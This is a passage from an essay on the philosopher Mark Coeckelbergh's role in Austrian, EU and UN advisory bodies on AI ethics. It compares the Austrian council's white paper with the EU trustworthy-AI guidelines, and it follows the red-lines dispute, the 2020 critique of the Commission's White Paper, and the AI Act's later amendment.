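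Critics have replied that this makes moral status arbitrary. If it depends on relations, a society could apparently deny it to a group of people by treating them badly. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, answered that moral status is a social fact rather than a matter of individual opinion, so it is not arbitrary within a given society. This does not remove the worry, because a whole society can be cruel. They also argued that their approach helps people to criticise such exclusion, but this would require a standard for judging some relations better than others.

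Another objection, from Henrik Skaug Sætra, is that the relational approach still depends on properties, because how people relate to a being depends on what the being is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh replied that they do not ignore properties, but that people only ever know them as they appear within a relationship. That is a reasonable point about knowledge, but it does not show that the properties themselves are irrelevant. If one of two identical-looking robots could feel pain, most people would want to know which one before deciding how to treat them. The dispute continues, and *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends the properties approach with reference to rationality, autonomy and self-awareness.

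The council took no side in this debate and asked only about machines that make decisions. It did not ask whether people could wrong a robot, a question Coeckelbergh had raised in his Social Trends Institute interview with the example of kicking one. The council did mention research showing that people feel compassion and affection for robots and will even lie for them. But it treated one-sided attachment mainly as a psychological risk that could leave users open to manipulation or make them lose interest in other people. This is closer to the work of Scheutz, whom the council cited here, than to Coeckelbergh's.

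His theory may also have been too abstract for policy work. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh wrote in 2025 that researchers still had to connect the theory to practical policy.

### Scheutz and built-in ethics

The white paper's recommendation to build ethical safeguards into machines is its closest match to any member's research. Scheutz had argued for such safeguards before he joined the council. In a joint paper, he and the psychologist Bertram Malle called for "explicit mechanisms for moral competence" in robotic architectures. *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) described this as an urgent need for all cognitive systems that operate among people. It came out on 28 December 2017, two months after the council constituted itself.

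Designers can give a car fixed precautions, such as always stopping at stop signs, but *Moral competency in autonomous agents* points out that they cannot anticipate every situation in which a robot might do harm. A car that can weigh the traffic law against the danger of a collision could cope with some of the situations its designers did not foresee.

A car with built-in ethics might make it harder to hold humans responsible, because its manufacturer could say that the car made its own decision. But if the engineers wrote its ethical rules explicitly and the car recorded how it used them, investigators could more easily find out whose mistake led to an accident. The council recommended both built-in ethics and human responsibility but did not explain how the two would work together.

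Even this match does not prove that Scheutz wrote the recommendation. Another member could have drafted it after hearing him speak, or the council could have taken it from the international engineering guidelines it cited. Nor does the resemblance between some passages and Coeckelbergh's work prove that he wrote them, since most of the ideas he shared with the council, such as human responsibility and early ethical reflection, were widespread in 2018.

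The conventional passages do not rule out Coeckelbergh as their writer either. His 2019 paper starts from the same conventional assumption that only humans can be responsible, and a philosopher writing for a minister may well leave out Levinas. The phrase about moral agents in a practical but not a philosophical sense could equally be a philosopher's reservation about a roboticist's idea or a roboticist's way of avoiding a philosophical argument.

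## The Austrian advice and Coeckelbergh's work for the European Union

While the Austrian council was drafting its white paper, Coeckelbergh and Köszegi were also helping to write ethics advice for the European Commission. According to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018), published that June, the EU expert group (AI HLEG) was to make recommendations on future AI policy and on ethical, legal and social issues. The council's task was similar, except that the Commission could turn the group's advice into law for the whole EU.

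The Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz adopted the Commission's general aims of April 2018 and recommended close ties between Austria's strategy process and the EU expert group. It saw exchange with such European bodies as part of its job, and it wanted to help the Austrian government shape European policy as well as follow it. The two members it shared with the expert group were the obvious channel, but the white paper doesn't mention any actual exchange.

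The council published its white paper on 22 November 2018, less than four weeks before the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December. That left very little time for the published white paper to influence a draft of about thirty pages. Coeckelbergh and Köszegi could have carried ideas between the two groups earlier, but no known record shows that they did. The council knew that EU guidelines were coming, because it mentioned the planned draft in an endnote.

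The expert group received more than 500 comments on its draft and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. On 26 June it published its second major text, the European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains 33 recommendations, mostly for EU institutions and member states.

### Five principles and seven requirements

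According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and must meet seven requirements. Most of these requirements have a counterpart in the council's five principles.

| EU expert group, 2019 | Closest idea in the council's principles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human freedom and autonomy | The group also wanted people to supervise the system |
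| Technical robustness and safety | Safe machines and secure software | The group added accuracy and a fallback plan; the council wanted people to feel safe too |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data protection | The group added the quality and integrity of data |
| Transparency | Decisions that those affected can understand | The group also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI |
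| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, diversity and inclusion | The group added access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on work, the economy and the environment | The group added future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | Responsibility stays with humans | The group added audits and redress |
| No separate requirement | Public debate on basic questions | The group wanted developers to involve those affected by a system |

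Many of the differences arise because the two texts had different purposes. The council was advising politicians on a national strategy, whereas the expert group wanted requirements that developers could check a particular system against. The expert group wrote an assessment list for this, tested it with outside organisations until December 2019 and published the final version in July 2020. The council did recommend audits, but as a policy measure rather than as one of its principles.

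Human oversight is the most important thing missing from the council's list. The expert group distinguished three forms of it. If a bank uses a program to decide on loans, a clerk might have to approve each decision (human-in-the-loop), or a supervisor might monitor the program and step in when something goes wrong (human-on-the-loop). The bank's managers might also decide whether and how to use the program (human-in-command). The council insisted that humans remain responsible for machines but did not ask that anyone be able to stop one. This is a gap because people can hardly be responsible for something they cannot control, as Coeckelbergh himself argued in 2019.

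The seven requirements do not include the council's built-in ethical safeguards, although the expert group did discuss technical methods for meeting the requirements. The list also leaves out the council's public debate on questions that no developer can settle.

The overlap is too general to show that Coeckelbergh influenced either list.

### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, another philosopher in the expert group, was unhappy with the guidelines as soon as they came out. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the world's best text on the subject. He thought "trustworthy AI" was a confused idea because only people can be trustworthy.

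Metzinger's more serious complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In a passage quoted in a mailing-list discussion of *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, he recalled that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, had asked him whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Three of the red lines disappeared, and the rest became "critical concerns".

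This is one participant's account, but the group's make-up is consistent with it. The European Commission (2022) told the European Parliament that the final group of 50 had 23 members from industry, 17 from universities and 10 from civil society and public bodies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that many of the EU's expert advisers, including academics, had funding ties to large technology companies. Coeckelbergh's position in the dispute over red lines is unknown.

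### The article of 2020

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. It set out options for legislation and investment, and the public could comment on them until 19 May. That spring, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a guest article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, that the white paper had disappointed many members of the expert group, who found it too vague, too early, too noncommittal and too unrealistic.

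They began by praising the Commission for still wanting AI to be trustworthy, although they pointed out that a government or company can misuse even a reliable and transparent system. They also liked its aim of combining AI research with the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, and suggested making both part of the recovery from the coronavirus pandemic. They welcomed its recognition of risks to mental safety. In their view, companies such as Facebook made money from anger and division, and used AI to make their users more predictable.

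They considered conformity assessment the strongest proposal. This is a mandatory check before an AI system goes on sale in Europe, wherever its maker is based. They saw it as a way to get developers to consider ethics early. For example, a company that will have to show how its hiring program treats women has a reason to test this while the program is still easy to change.

However, the Commission wanted these checks only for high-risk uses in certain sectors. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh thought the division into high and low risk was much too crude and might become a "Trojan horse". Anything not clearly marked as high-risk could enter the European market and do harm later, or in a field where nobody expected it. For example, software that reads players' emotions in a video game might end up in job interviews. They suspected that the Commission wanted to be strict with public services such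 as health while leaving private business alone.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also criticised the Commission for ignoring the expert group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. They argued that companies and public institutions would need hundreds of well-trained ethicists in the coming decades.

The other omission was autonomous weapons. They pointed out that in 2018 the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 to call for negotiations on a binding ban. They feared that the Commission's ideal of human oversight would not survive an arms race, and they asked whether the arms industry had intervened.

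Finally, they complained that the Commission had not asked the group for direct input, waited for its final results, or even sent its members a copy of the publication, which they learned about from the media. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

### The Commission's side

The Commission is not known to have replied directly to the article, but *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the think tank cep, explains that the Commission used risk categories to keep the rules proportionate. Checking every spam filter as strictly as a surgical robot would cost a lot and protect few people.

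The categories were also less crude than the article suggests. The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that an application would count as high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would normally be exempt from the stricter rules. The Commission also planned to treat some uses, such as recruitment, as high-risk in every sector. Since private companies recruit people and run much of Europe's transport and energy supply, the stricter rules would have affected private business too. The objection to a fixed list of sectors is stronger, because a dangerous use in an unlisted sector could go unchecked until someone changed the list.

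The Commission stated openly that it was not dealing with military AI. This may simply be because defence is mainly a matter for the member states, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh gave no evidence that the arms industry had been involved. One can still object to leaving out the uses of AI where human oversight matters most.

The European Commission later described the group's work as "central" to its approach to AI and as a resource for the Commission's White Paper. This is consistent with the complaint about the process, since officials can draw on a group's published reports without showing it their draft. The Commission had not waited for the assessment list, but it had already had the guidelines and recommendations for months.

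Other members of the group were happier with what it had achieved. ALLAI's founders, including the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, were proud of the recommendations and listed a ban on the mass scoring of individuals as their first highlight in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) called the assessment list groundbreaking, but DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association and companies were free not to use the list. Neither statement addresses the complaint about the Commission's White Paper.

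The group's call for a ban on social scoring is better evidence against the "fig leaf" charge, because the EU later prohibited the practice by law. Others had also called for a ban, so the group cannot take all the credit.

### How the council had handled the same questions

Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission's risk categories, although the council's white paper also separated "unproblematic" from "sensitive" applications. The council used its categories only to choose pilot projects and decide which of them needed a controlled setting. Putting an application in the wrong one would lead to a badly designed trial, whereas a mistake in the Commission's categories could exempt a product from legal checks altogether.

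The council also treated uncertainty differently from the Commission. Its sensitive category included applications whose consequences were still unclear, while the Commission's plan would have counted any application that nobody had classified as high-risk as low-risk. The 2020 article is quite close to the Austrian advice on this point.

The council said even less about weapons than the Commission did. Its white paper does not discuss autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI, and does not explain the omission. It describes how well drones can fly through narrow openings without mentioning their military uses. Its only reference to the military is an endnote quoting a definition of cognitive systems from a US Department of Defense document.

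The omission is understandable because the council worked for a transport ministry, but it addressed its recommendations to every ministry concerned and could have included a sentence on weapons. Coeckelbergh may have suggested one and failed to persuade the others, or he may not have raised the subject. Either way, he endorsed a text that left out weapons, and fifteen months later he criticised the Commission for the same omission.

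The council also did not ask for ethics professorships or propose training specialists in AI ethics. It listed mechatronics, automation, mathematics and statistics among the technical skills Austria needed, and it wanted people to learn to cooperate across disciplines.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It replaced the Commission's list of sectors with a list of high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing loan applications. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk whether a hospital or a supermarket uses it. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a lift. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring.

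This answers much of the objection to sectors. The Commission can also add purposes to the list as risks change, though only within the areas that the Act already covers. But a harmful system that is not on the list can usually go on sale without a conformity assessment. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself, which is weaker than an outside inspection. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

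The main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, just before most of these duties were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Businesses had worried that the technical standards and guidelines they needed were not ready. The assessments that Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised in 2020 will become compulsory for hiring programs almost eight years after the Commission proposed them.

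Coeckelbergh criticised this trend before the amendment was final. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an interview published in the Belgian magazine *Knack* on 1 April (Hulstaert, 2026), he said that Europe presented itself as the world's AI regulator but was inconsistent. He said the current Commission was already weakening the rules while the power of the big technology companies kept growing. He also thought that regulation alone was not enough, and that Europe should develop its own technology to high ethical standards and make it good enough to be a credible alternative.

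"Weakening" fairly describes the postponement but not the whole amendment, which also added prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Some critics wanted the EU to loosen the Act much further. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time.

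### Later advisory posts

Coeckelbergh kept accepting advisory posts after 2020, despite his disappointment with the EU expert group. His biography lists positions on the expert council of the Austrian UNESCO Commission and on Belgium's Federal Advisory Committee on Data and Artificial Intelligence. The UNESCO Commission's advisory board on AI ethics first met on 5 July 2023. Its founding statement, *Zur Dringlichkeit der Umsetzung der UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission, 2023), commits the board to helping put UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice in Austria. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation and must report on their progress every four years.

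His most prominent post is on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Their term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel publishes an annual report for international discussions on AI. In the *Knack* interview, Coeckelbergh compared the panel to the UN's climate panel and said it tries to provide the knowledge on which governments can base global policy but does not write laws.

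In *Belgian philosopher*, an interview for the UN's information service UNRIC, Coeckelbergh called the work of the panel and other advisory bodies "very meaningful", even while international cooperation is under pressure. He thought binding global rules were unlikely any time soon but considered it important to prepare for them. This goal is more modest than that of the 2020 article, in which he and Metzinger had expected the Commission to act on detailed proposals, and a panel that supplies knowledge can meet it even if governments are slow to use that knowledge.

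He was less content with the panel's scope, which excludes military AI. He told *Knack* that he had criticised this internally because it leaves out part of the overall picture.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report left unclear how the panel understands, protects and demonstrates its independence, which they regard as the source of its value. Dignum had served with Coeckelbergh on the EU expert group.
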